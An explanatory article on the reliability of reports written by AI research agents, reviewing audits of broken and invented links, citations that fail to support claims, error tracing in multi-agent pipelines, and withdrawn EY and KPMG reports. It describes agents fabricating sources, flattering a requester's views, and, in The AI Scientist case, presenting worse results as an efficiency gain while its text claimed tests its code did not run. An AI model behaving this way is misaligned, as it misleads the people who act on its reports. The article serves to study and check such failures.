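# How Reliable Are Research Reports Written by Autonomous AI Agents, and How Can They Be Checked?

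## What does a research agent do, and what would make its report reliable?

A research agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that plans, searches, reads, uses tools and writes a report over many steps without a person directing each one. Companies usually sell such agents under the name "deep research". *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) audited products of this kind from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and You.com. The requester, meaning the person or organization that asks for the report, types in a question and receives a long document with links to sources. The requester then has to decide how much of it to believe, preferably without doing the research again.

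Research agents grew out of retrieval-augmented generation, a simpler technique in which a program searches a fixed collection of documents and a model answers from the results. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages beyond it. "Agentic search" finds facts and returns short answers. "Integrated research" combines mixed and sometimes conflicting evidence into structured reports, such as market analyses and policy briefs. A "full-stack AI scientist" also proposes hypotheses and runs experiments.

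### One run, from question to report

Suppose a city council asks whether low-emission zones reduce hospital admissions for asthma. The agent first splits this into sub-questions, such as which cities have these zones, how air quality and asthma admissions changed there, and what else changed in the same years. Shi and colleagues distinguish parallel planning, where the agent writes all the sub-questions at once, from sequential planning, where each answer shapes the next question. Parallel planning is quicker, but the agent fixes its questions before it has read anything, so it cannot redirect the search if it finds something surprising.

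Then the agent sends out queries. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system in which a controlling model, the orchestrator, creates tasks that each pair a search query with a short description of what to look for. Reader agents extract the matching information from the pages, and another agent merges the extracts into a mini-report for each task. The wording of the description can exclude relevant evidence. For example, if the description is "evidence of falling admissions", a reader agent may extract nothing from a page that reports no change.

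Many retrieval systems convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and rank passages by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that this measures whether a passage is on the same topic as the query, not whether it supports the claim. A query about zones reducing asthma brings up pages that mention zones and asthma, whether they report an effect, report none or address a different question, so the agent has to read them to tell which is which.

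A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), so the agent makes notes. In an account of its own research agent, quoted by Simon Willison in June 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that "the essence of search is compression". In its agent, several subagents search at the same time, each with its own context window, and condense what they find for a lead agent. Condensing loses detail. If a study found its effect only in children under five and the notes omit that restriction, the model that writes the report from those notes cannot restore it.

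The last step is writing the report. In Anthropic's design, according to the software vendor page ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a separate agent adds the citations after the research has ended, going through the documents and the report to work out where each one belongs. A citation added this way shows that the program found a document to match a sentence it had already written, which is not quite the same as showing where the claim came from. Readers can miss this difference because they tend to picture an author writing each sentence with the source open.

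Some systems add a reviewer agent. Rasheed and colleagues point out that the reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it can confirm that the draft agrees with the notes and still miss a mistake in the notes. An agent's trajectory is the full record of its plans, queries, pages opened, tool calls and drafts. It lets a checker see what the agent did, but it does not by itself connect each claim with the passage that supports it.

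### Syntheses, data analyses and proofs

A research agent may produce a synthesis of sources, an analysis of data or a mathematical proof, and one document can combine them.

A synthesis is based on what other people have written. To check one, the checker goes through its claim-citation pairs, each consisting of a statement in the report and the source given for it. For each pair, the checker opens the source and looks for the statement. Checking every pair still doesn't show what the agent read and left out, or what it never looked for.

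To check a data analysis, the checker reruns the code on the same data to see whether the same numbers come out, and then has to judge whether those numbers answer the question. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case from an outside evaluation of The AI Scientist, an early system from Sakana AI that designs, runs and writes up machine-learning experiments. The task was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while keeping its accuracy. The agent's new training schedule increased both accuracy and computation. In its manuscript, the agent presented this as improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. Rerunning the code would not have exposed the fault, which was in the conclusion drawn from the measurements.

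Another manuscript from the same system had a different error. The plan called for cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from its training, at several settings. After revisions, the code effectively tested only one setting, but the text still described several. A checker has to compare the text with the code to catch this.

Each line of a proof must follow from the axioms and earlier lines, without relying on sources or data. Once the proof is in a formal language, a program such as Lean can check every line, regardless of who or what wrote it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem the requester cared about. No program can check a synthesis or a data analysis in this way, and their reliability depends on a longer list of conditions.

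### The chain of conditions

Suppose the council's report includes the sentence "admissions fell by 12 per cent after the zone opened", with a link to a hospital study. For the claim to be reliable, the study has to exist, contain the 12 per cent figure for that zone and period, and be trustworthy. It may not be trustworthy if the zone's promoters paid for it or if it covers a single winter. These conditions apply to each claim separately.

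For the report's conclusion that zones reduce admissions to be reliable, the agent must also have looked for evidence against it, such as cities where admissions did not change after a zone opened. The conclusion must follow from the evidence. A fall in admissions after a zone opened is weak evidence if admissions fell just as much in cities without one. Finally, the agent's stated confidence must be calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the statements it calls 80 per cent likely turn out to be true.

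If any one of these conditions fails, the conclusion can fail too, however well the others hold, and the risk grows with each claim the conclusion needs. Suppose a conclusion needs five independent claims, each 90 per cent likely to be true. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. With ten such claims, it is 35 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance that all five are true, each would need to be about 98 per cent likely.

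Ninety per cent may also be too high for a single claim. Suppose, for illustration, that a cited source exists 99 per cent of the time, that an existing source contains the claim 90 per cent of the time, and that a source containing the claim is right 95 per cent of the time. The claim passes all three tests 85 per cent of the time, and five such claims all pass 43 per cent of the time. Venkit and colleagues found citation accuracy of only 40 to 80 per cent across the 2025 systems they audited, though a true sentence can have a bad citation.

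Assuming that claims are independent is a simplification, because claims that an agent took from the same page tend to be wrong together. If five claims are each 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from 50 per cent, when no two errors ever coincide, to 90 per cent, when they always do.

The 59 per cent is the probability that every premise holds, not that the conclusion is true, since a conclusion can be true for reasons the agent never found. Some claims are also redundant. If either of two independent studies would be enough to support a point, and each is 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that at least one is right is 99 per cent. So a reader with an hour does best to start by checking the claims that the conclusion needs.

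### Four faults

A fabricated source is a cited work or web address that never existed. The council's report might credit its asthma figure to an article with plausible authors in a real journal that never published it. An unsupported citation points to a real source that does not contain the claim. Rasheed and colleagues give the example of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers whose chemists had used different catalysts or starting materials. Fabrication is easier to catch because the reader only has to look the work up, whereas catching an unsupported citation requires opening the paper and understanding it.

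Confirmation bias means seeking, opening or weighing evidence in a way that favours a hypothesis already held. An agent that assumes low-emission zones work, and searches for "low-emission zone health benefits" but never for "low-emission zone no effect", can produce a biased report even if every citation is correct. Sycophancy means shifting a conclusion towards what the requester believes or wants, beyond what the evidence warrants. An agent is sycophantic if it gives a more favourable verdict because the council mentioned that it had already voted for a zone.

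A sycophantic conclusion and one that grew out of the agent's own starting hypothesis can look identical in a report. One way to tell them apart is to ask the question again with the opposite remark. The sycophantic conclusion changes to match the remark, while the other should stay roughly the same.

### Polish and usefulness

These faults may not show in the prose. Rasheed and colleagues describe the writing step as one that turns whatever material the agent has accumulated into fluent text, and that fluency can hide missing controls and thin evidence. Tidy footnotes hinted at care when a person had to spend hours on them, but an agent produces them with almost no effort. A long list of sources is also a poor guide to reliability. Venkit and colleagues found that systems listing many links often leave them uncited in the text, which creates a false impression of validation.

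A report's usefulness is different from its reliability. A report with several bad citations may still save a specialist days of work if she wants a reading list and plans to open every source, and a completely accurate report can be useless if it answers a question nobody had. Reliability matters most when readers will act on a report without opening its sources, and there is some reason to think this is common. In March, Defense One (2026) described research from the Wharton business school which found that people using language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results and follow the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

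### Why compare agents with intelligence services?

Readers of intelligence reports have long been in the requester's position. *AI and expertise*, an article from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence by a counterintelligence analyst with the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe what they cannot and interpret it for them. A minister cannot sit in on another government's meetings, for example, so a service gathers the information, works out what it means and delivers a report. The minister may have to act on that report long before the truth comes out, if it ever does. The services therefore developed ways to judge a report by how it was produced. They grade sources, compare rival explanations and, in the United States, follow a written analytic standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203.

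The comparison is imperfect. Someone who requests a report from an agent can usually open its sources, whereas a minister cannot consult the secret informant quoted in an intelligence report. The minister can, however, ask the analyst what she left out. An agent will also answer that question, but it generates new text to do so, and that text may not match the trajectory.

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis also expects AI tools to help analysts draft key judgements and compare drafts with the agency's standards. It is less clear how much humans contributed to the report. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it the first "fully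 autonomous" intelligence report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes a similar claim in its headline, but its text says only that the report "may be the first" with no human involvement. The event host's summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, uses the term "AI-assisted". All four accounts rely on the same speech, so they are not independent evidence. None of them names the model, the report's subject or any test of its accuracy.

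A case from the same spring shows what a bad report can lead to. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story, describes a report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. The report said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Anonymous sources in the passages reproduced by Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) say armed personnel were preparing to board and military planes were already in the air when officials investigated the report. They found that an analyst at a special operations command had written it using a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. This case involved a person using a chatbot, not an agent working alone, but the officials caught the error by asking how the analyst had put the report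 together, which any reader who cannot see the facts can also do.

The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* retold the story the next day and credited the discovery to the analyst, which CNN's text does not support. The Post article also noted that CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying.

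## How often do the citations fail?

A reader can check whether a citation's link opens, whether the cited work exists, whether it is on the subject, and whether it supports the claim. A citation can pass some of these checks and fail others. The link to a real study may be mistyped, for example. In late 2025 the Canadian arm of the consulting firm EY published a report on loyalty-card fraud that cites a 2022 McKinsey study. No such study exists, according to *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation by GPTZero, which sells citation-checking software. The citation links to McKinsey's home page, so a program that only tests whether links open would pass it.

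Researchers also differ in whether they count links, references, claim-citation pairs, whole statements or recorded failures. The same report can have 2 per cent of its links broken and half of its claims unsupported, so readers can't infer the failure rate on one test from the rate on another.

### Does the address open?

A program can test a link by requesting the page as a browser would and reading the status code the server returns. A code of 404 means the server has no page at that address, and 403 means it refuses access. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested more than 220,000 links from AI systems this way in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*.

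Their main comparison uses only 23,269 of those links, taken from ten systems' answers to the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, a public test set. Two were research agents, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and OpenAI's Deep Research. The other eight were search-augmented models, which run a web search and answer in a single step. The share of links that did not open ranged from 5.4 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 18.5 per cent for the Gemini agent.

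A second set of 168,021 links came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which answered expert questions in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2 per cent of the links failed to open, ranging from 5.4 per cent in business to 11.4 per cent in theology. Rao and colleagues took these links from the lists of pages that the search tools returned, not from the text of the answers, so the figure partly measures how up to date the search indexes were.

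All these rates depend on what counts as a failure. Many academic publishers block programs, so Rao and colleagues did not count 403 (access refused) codes as failures. When they opened a sample of the blocked pages in a real browser, 99.7 per cent were still there. Reddit, which supplied 18 per cent of GPT-5.1's links, also turns away programs that send many requests. Rao and colleagues checked some of the Reddit links by hand and then counted all of them as working, which gave GPT-5.1 a failure rate of 8.5 per cent. If they had counted all the Reddit links as dead, the rate would have been 26.7 per cent.

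### Did the page ever exist?

A dead link may point to a page that has disappeared or to one that never existed. To tell these apart, Rao and colleagues looked up each dead address in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. They classed a link as stale if the archive had a copy of the page, and otherwise as hallucinated, meaning that the system had probably invented it. By this rule, each of the ten systems invented between 3.0 and 13.3 per cent of its links.

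The archive does not hold every page, though. Suppose 100 of an agent's links are dead, of which 60 once worked and 40 were invented. If the archive has copies of only 45 of the 60, the check labels 55 links as invented instead of 40. An agent that cites obscure pages will therefore get a worse score than it deserves. The check makes the opposite mistake when a website sends every unknown address to its home page, because an invented link then opens and the checker never looks it up in the archive.

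Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, mainly because they left out blocked and ambiguous links, some of which are dead. But they also concede in a footnote that missing archive copies inflate their count of invented links, by an amount they did not measure. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the one they report.

The evidence that links were invented is strongest for four of OpenAI's search-augmented models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their "mini" versions. Together they had only about 110 dead links, but the archive had no copy of any of them. It should have had some if these were real pages that had gone offline. By contrast, about two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent were stale, as one would expect if it found real pages through a slightly outdated index.

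Rao and colleagues found that the two agents together had apparently invented 10.7 per cent of their links, against 4.8 per cent for the eight search-augmented models. The pooled figure mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which supplied 73 per cent of the agents' links and had a rate of 13.3 per cent. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 per cent, lower than the rates of six of the eight simpler models. Gemini's agent also cited more links per task, 113 against 41, so its average report contained about 15 apparently invented links, compared with one or two in OpenAI's.

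Broken links are at least easy to repair. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a program that requests an address, checks the archive if the server returns a 404 error, and labels the link live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. When three models could use it to find and replace broken links while answering 435 questions, the share of broken links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also used the program but kept proposing links the program had flagged, and 7.5 per cent of its links were still broken at the end.

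The starting figures in this experiment call for caution because they differ sharply from earlier results. On the full set of questions, with the earlier counting rule, GPT-5.1 had done slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (8.5 against 9.4 per cent). With a new rule and a fifth of the questions, it did three times worse. Also, because urlhealth tests only the address, a model can pass its check by replacing a dead link with a live page that does not contain the claim.

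### Invented references in scientific papers

References in scientific papers often have no web address, so a checker has to search for the title. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, did this for 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They first searched two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. They then cleaned up the titles that had no match, searched again, and finally tried Google Scholar. Some real works still had no match because of garbled formatting or because no catalogue lists them.

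To handle this, Zhao and colleagues took the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the rise since then as invented. They cannot identify which references are invented. But as long as the gaps in the catalogues have not grown, they do not inflate the total the way gaps in the archive inflate a count of invented links.

By August 2025 the rise amounted to 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv and 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, two servers where scientists post papers before peer review. It was 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles, and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which holds working papers in social science and law. Zhao and colleagues project from these figures that 146,932 invented references entered the four collections in 2025.

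These rates are far below those for agents' links, but they cover every reference in every paper, including those that people found and typed themselves. The authors also had a chance to remove invented references before posting. When researchers asked models directly for references in experiments from 2023 to 2025, the models invented between 19.9 and 91.4 per cent of them, according to a review by Zhao and colleagues.

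Most of the increase comes from papers where at most a tenth of the references lack a match, so the affected papers look normal. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained after peer review.

Checking whether a cited paper exists is also becoming harder. Zhao and colleagues accept a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, but a growing number of titles appear there only because other papers cite them. An invented title will eventually pass this test if enough authors copy it.

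### Does the source support the claim?

The other two tests require reading the source. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, automated them for 14 models, using 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote reports with links. A program then split the reports into claim-citation pairs and fetched the cited pages. A model judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's output, decided whether each page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the facts, numbers and dates in it. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts on support by hand to bring it into line with their own. Their results for the 11 commercial models, as percentages, were:

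| Model | Link opens | On the subject | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
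| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

The other three, all open models, produced properly cited reports for only 17 to 40 per cent of the questions, and their support rates ranged from 24 to 51 per cent.

Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, and 94 per cent of its citations led to a page on the right subject, but only 48 per cent led to a page that supported the claim. So at least 46 per cent of its citations led to a relevant page that did not support the claim. A reader who clicks on a few links to see whether they look right will not notice this.

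Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, which is a little misleading. The judge fails a claim if the source contradicts it or does not mention it, or if the judge is uncertain. GPT-5.4's score therefore means that a reader could not confirm 52 per cent of its sentences from the source given, not that those sentences were false.

Newer versions sometimes scored lower than older ones. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above Sonnet 4.5. All of these models were available by May 2026, so the figures may not hold for models in use in December. The support rate also fell when Onweller and colleagues let two of the models search for longer.

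### How a program cuts a report into claims

The program that Onweller and colleagues used applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a paragraph in the council's report explains, in four sentences, what a low-emission zone is, when the city introduced one, how many cars it affected and that asthma admissions fell by 12 per cent, with a link to the hospital study at the end. The program would pair each sentence with the link, and if the study supports only the last sentence, the score would be 25 per cent. A program that pairs the link only with the sentence just before it would give a score of 100 per cent. Neither rule is always right, because some writers use a closing reference for the whole paragraph and others mean it only for the last figure.

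Long sentences cause a similar problem. If a report says "a 2021 study of 40,000 children found that admissions fell by 12 per cent", but the study dates from 2020, a checker who treats the sentence as one claim fails it. A checker who splits it into the year, the number of children and the fall passes two claims out of three. Splitting the sentence shows where the error is, but it gives the year as much weight in the score as the fall in admissions, which is what the council will act on.

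### DeepTRACE and its eight measures

Venkit and colleagues compared every statement in an answer with every source listed, whether or not the answer connected the two. Their audit, DeepTRACE, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 and records how public products answered 303 questions as of 27 August 2025. It uses two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. A tick in the first grid means that the statement cites the source. A tick in the second means that the source supports the statement, according to a model judge. Two of the eight measures compare the grids:

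- Citation accuracy = ticks that appear in both grids ÷ all ticks in the first
- Citation thoroughness = ticks that appear in both grids ÷ all ticks in the second

In Venkit and colleagues' worked example, an answer has seven statements, five sources and seven citations. Four of the citations are to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57 per cent. There are ten pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the answer cites four of them, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40 per cent. The third measure is relevance, and six of the seven statements are relevant to the question. One of those six has no support in any listed source, so the fourth measure, the rate of unsupported statements, is 1/6, or 17 per cent. It is therefore correct to describe the same answer as having 43 per cent of its citations wrong or 17 per cent of its relevant statements unsupported.

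Two more measures concern the source list. One is the share of listed sources that the answer never cites. The other, source necessity, is the smallest number of sources needed to cover every supported statement, divided by the number listed. The last two measures, one-sidedness and overconfidence, apply only to debate questions.

Among the research agents, citation accuracy was 79 per cent for GPT-5's, 72 per cent for You.com's, 62 per cent for Copilot's and 58 per cent for Perplexity's. Gemini's is given as 50.3 per cent in the results table but 40.3 per cent in the text. The share of unsupported statements ranged from 12.5 per cent for GPT-5's agent to 97.5 per cent for Perplexity's. These shares need more caution because, for three of the seven configurations in the table, the relevant and unsupported shares add up to exactly 100 per cent, which the definitions do not explain. Venkit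 and colleagues also excluded the roughly 15 per cent of web pages that their software could not read, whereas Onweller and colleagues counted such pages as failed links.

Two studies of whether citations support the claims attached to them can produce very different results for the same product. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, created FINDER by having experts rewrite the DeepResearch Bench tasks to make them longer and stricter. On these tasks, Perplexity's agent had a citation accuracy of 5 per cent, compared with 58 per cent in the other study. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agent scored 57 per cent and OpenAI's o3 agent 66 per cent. The two studies used different questions, dates and scoring methods, and any of these could account for the gap.

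Zhang and colleagues also sorted the faults in about 1,000 reports into 14 kinds, a scheme they call DEFT. The most common, at 19 per cent, was "strategic content fabrication", which covers terms, methods and references that look professional but have no factual basis. Gathering too little outside information came next at 16 per cent. These are shares of all the faults found, so they don't show how many reports contain a fabrication.

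### One-sided answers

Venkit and colleagues also measured balance on 168 of their questions. These questions came from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public debates, and their wording favors one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The researchers counted an answer as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side.

GPT-5's agent gave one-sided answers to 55 per cent of these questions, Perplexity's and You.com's to 63 per cent, Gemini's to 80 per cent and Copilot's to 95 per cent. Only ARI, a second You.com agent, gave none. The agents' answers were more cautiously worded than those from ordinary AI search. Fewer than 20 per cent were both one-sided and strongly confident, compared with 82 per cent for Perplexity's search mode.

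This test is lenient, since one dissenting sentence is enough to pass. But a question that starts "Why can alternative energy not" asks for reasons on one side, so some of these answers may have just done what the question asked. Venkit and colleagues show GPT-5's agent giving one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, which suggests that it was following the wording rather than a fixed view. None of the citation measures would detect this one-sidedness.

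### Two withdrawn reports

EY's 44-page loyalty-card report names three employees as its authors. GPTZero found that almost all the web addresses in its list of sources are broken or fake, and that more than half of the titles match no real work. The report values the world's loyalty points at $200 billion on one page, then gives the same figure for unredeemed points alone on a later page. GPTZero found the non-existent McKinsey study, under the same title, in a financial technology blog post from six months earlier, so EY's authors or their software may have copied it from there. GPTZero's detector classed the report's text as AI-generated, but GPTZero does not identify the tool used. EY withdrew the report in May 2026, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*.

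GPTZero published the next case in the series, *Chasing the Hallucinations* on KPMG, on 12 June 2026. It examines an October 2025 KPMG report on customer experience and agentic AI, which contains case studies of named companies and 45 references. GPTZero judged that five of the references point accurately to a real source, 28 resemble a real source but get the title, author or date wrong, and 12 are too vague to trace. City AM correctly stated that 40 of the 45 titles are fake, but readers could take this to mean that KPMG cited 40 works that do not exist.

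GPTZero then checked whether the 33 traceable sources support the claims they are cited for. Its table lists 12 that do, seven that do in part and 14 that do not. Only one of the five accurate references fully supports its claim, compared with six of the 16 that GPTZero labels hallucinations. Deleting every reference with a garbled title would have removed some sources that support their claims and kept some that do not. One of the failures is a page about the telecoms company KPN, in which the "agents" are human staff. Another is a Japanese railway's 2019 press release, which KPMG cited for the railway's use of AI agents but which does not mention AI.

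UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the Financial Times that KPMG's report wrongly described their use of AI, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* reports that the Financial Times also verified GPTZero's findings. KPMG told City AM that it had removed the report and was reviewing how it came to be published.

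It is still unclear how KPMG's staff produced the report. GPTZero suspects they used an AI referencing tool, because people do not usually paraphrase title after title or give an article's subject as its author. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. A research agent may have written the whole report, or a person may have written it and used a chatbot for the references. Without a trajectory or drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether the errors arose in the search, the notes or the writing.

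## At which step do the errors enter?

Suppose the council's report contains the sentence "asthma admissions fell by 12 per cent", but the study it cites found that fall only in children under five. A reader agent may have left the age limit out of its notes, another agent may have lost it when merging the notes, or the writer may have dropped it. The finished sentence looks the same in each case. To find out which step introduced the error, a checker has to use the trajectory to compare each step's input with its output.

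### Comparing each step with its evidence

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, did this for six agents: the commercial products Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok, and an open-source system from Salesforce. The commercial products do not release convenient logs, so the researchers rebuilt their trajectories from the progress displays on their web pages. These displays may omit some of what an agent does, and Grok's showed no planning at all.

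A program then split the plans into single actions, the summaries into single claims and the question into single requirements. It checked each claim in the final report against the documents cited for it. If those documents did not support the claim, it searched everything else the agent had retrieved. It labelled the claim a misattribution if it found support there and a fabrication if it found none.

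The first version of the paper, from January 2026, sorted errors by whether they arose in planning or summarizing, and by whether they were explicit or implicit. The later version has four categories. Grounding errors are the fabrications and misattributions. Intent errors are actions that stray from the question and requirements that the agent never addresses. Propagation errors are actions that build on an earlier unsupported claim. "Noise-induced" errors are failures to use relevant passages that the agent had already retrieved. The later version gives these rates, in per cent:

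| Agent | Claims fabricated | Claims misattributed | Requirements neglected | Actions off the question | Actions built on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 18.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 18.4 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 28.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

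The agents' planning failed mostly by omission. For example, an agent asked to find full-time jobs might leave out the full-time requirement. The agents rarely planned actions unrelated to the question. However, the columns count different things, so we can't use them to tell whether planning or summarizing does more harm.

These rates are also higher than a user should expect on ordinary questions, because Zhan and colleagues ran two other agents on a large pool of questions and kept the 75 that produced the most errors. They added 25 questions with no answer, each made by changing a detail in a solvable one. Gemini rejected none of these 25. Salesforce's agent rejected 20 and Qwen's rejected 18, but neither got any of the 25 answerable short questions right, so they may have been reluctant to answer anything.

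"Fabrication" here means making a claim that nothing in the recorded trajectory supports. Such a claim may still be true, because the model may have learned it in training. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a November test of agents on financial tasks, checks claims first against the trajectory and then against outside sources. Between 43 and 91 per cent of the claims without support in the trajectory turned out to be true. A reader still can't check these claims from the report, but that is a different problem from the claims being false.

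### Do early errors cause later ones?

For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57 per cent of the errors that led to other errors occurred in the first third of the run. Zhan and colleagues describe a "domino effect" and recommend correcting errors early. Their program links two unsupported claims when the first implies the second, but the model could also have made the same mistake twice. Early errors also have more later steps in which to reappear, so the first third would contain more than a third of these errors even if the agent were equally error-prone throughout.

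The researchers also found that agents used fewer passages from later searches, even when those passages were more relevant. They call this an anchor effect and suspect that early findings fill the model's context and crowd out later ones. An agent that had already found what it needed would also use fewer later passages.

The second bias they report, a preference for repeated information, is less convincing. They grouped passages with similar content and found that, among equally relevant groups, agents ignored 84 per cent of the small ones and 74 per cent of the large ones. But a group counts as used if the agent used any passage in it. An agent that used 5 per cent of passages, picked at random, would ignore 86 per cent of groups with three passages and 60 per cent of groups with ten, even though it had no preference for repeated information.

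### Which agent in a team made the mistake?

Many research agents are teams of agents, and the open-source teams have complete logs. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source teams: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the chapters.

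The method judges each agent only against the material it received, so if a searcher invents a figure and the researcher copies it, the method attributes the error to the searcher. A model judge, GPT-5 mini, sorts the errors into four types. If an agent writes "admissions fell by 12 per cent" and its input does not support the figure, the error is a hallucination. If the input contains the figure but gives no source, the error is uncited input. If the input gives a source and the agent drops it, the error is uncited output. If the claim needs two sources and the agent keeps only one, the error is insufficient citation.

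Hirsch and colleagues ran each team on 20 tasks and sampled up to 200 outputs per role. The first five rows below show the percentage of outputs with a mistake. The last row shows the percentage of errors in the final reports that the method traced to the orchestrator.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
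| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |
| Final errors traced to orchestrator | 84.7 | 52.6 | 100.0 |

Summarizing one page at a time seems to introduce few errors. MS-Agent's searcher does this with GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in the system, and made a mistake in under 1 per cent of its summaries. AI-Q's searcher summarizes all the results of a query together, and 62 per cent of its sentences had a mistake. The two systems differ in other ways too, but the researcher and reporter agents, which also combine material from several pages, made many mistakes as well.

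The strength of the model matters at the later steps. AI-Q and MS-Agent give their orchestrators stronger models than their researchers, and most of the orchestrators' mistakes concern citations. MS-Agent's final reports, for example, sometimes cite the number of an internal note instead of a source. TrajectoryKit runs the small open model gpt-oss-20b in every role. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attributed it to a source, and 95 per cent of the errors in its final reports were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues did not swap models within a system, so they present the role of model strength as an observation.

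AI-Q's researcher makes mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator, yet the tracing program attributes 85 per cent of the final errors to the orchestrator. One reason is that much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. Another is that the program works backwards from the finished sentence and stops at the first agent it finds with a mistake. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the program attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

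The labels are uncertain too. When people classified 50 of AI-Q's sentences, their labels matched the program's for 76 per cent.

Hirsch and colleagues used these results to test two fixes to AI-Q, this time on 50 tasks. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes. The other instructed it not to use information without a citation. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5 per cent to about 70 per cent with each fix, and the quality of the reports did not change significantly. The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so chance could explain some of the gain, but the comparison is more precise than those errors imply because the questions were the same each time.

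### The first mistake or the last

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026), by contrast, uses a model judge to find the one step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The judge's instructions are to favour the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but still went wrong, and not to choose a later step just because the failure is easier to see there. Under this rule, the researcher who invented the figure would probably get the blame.

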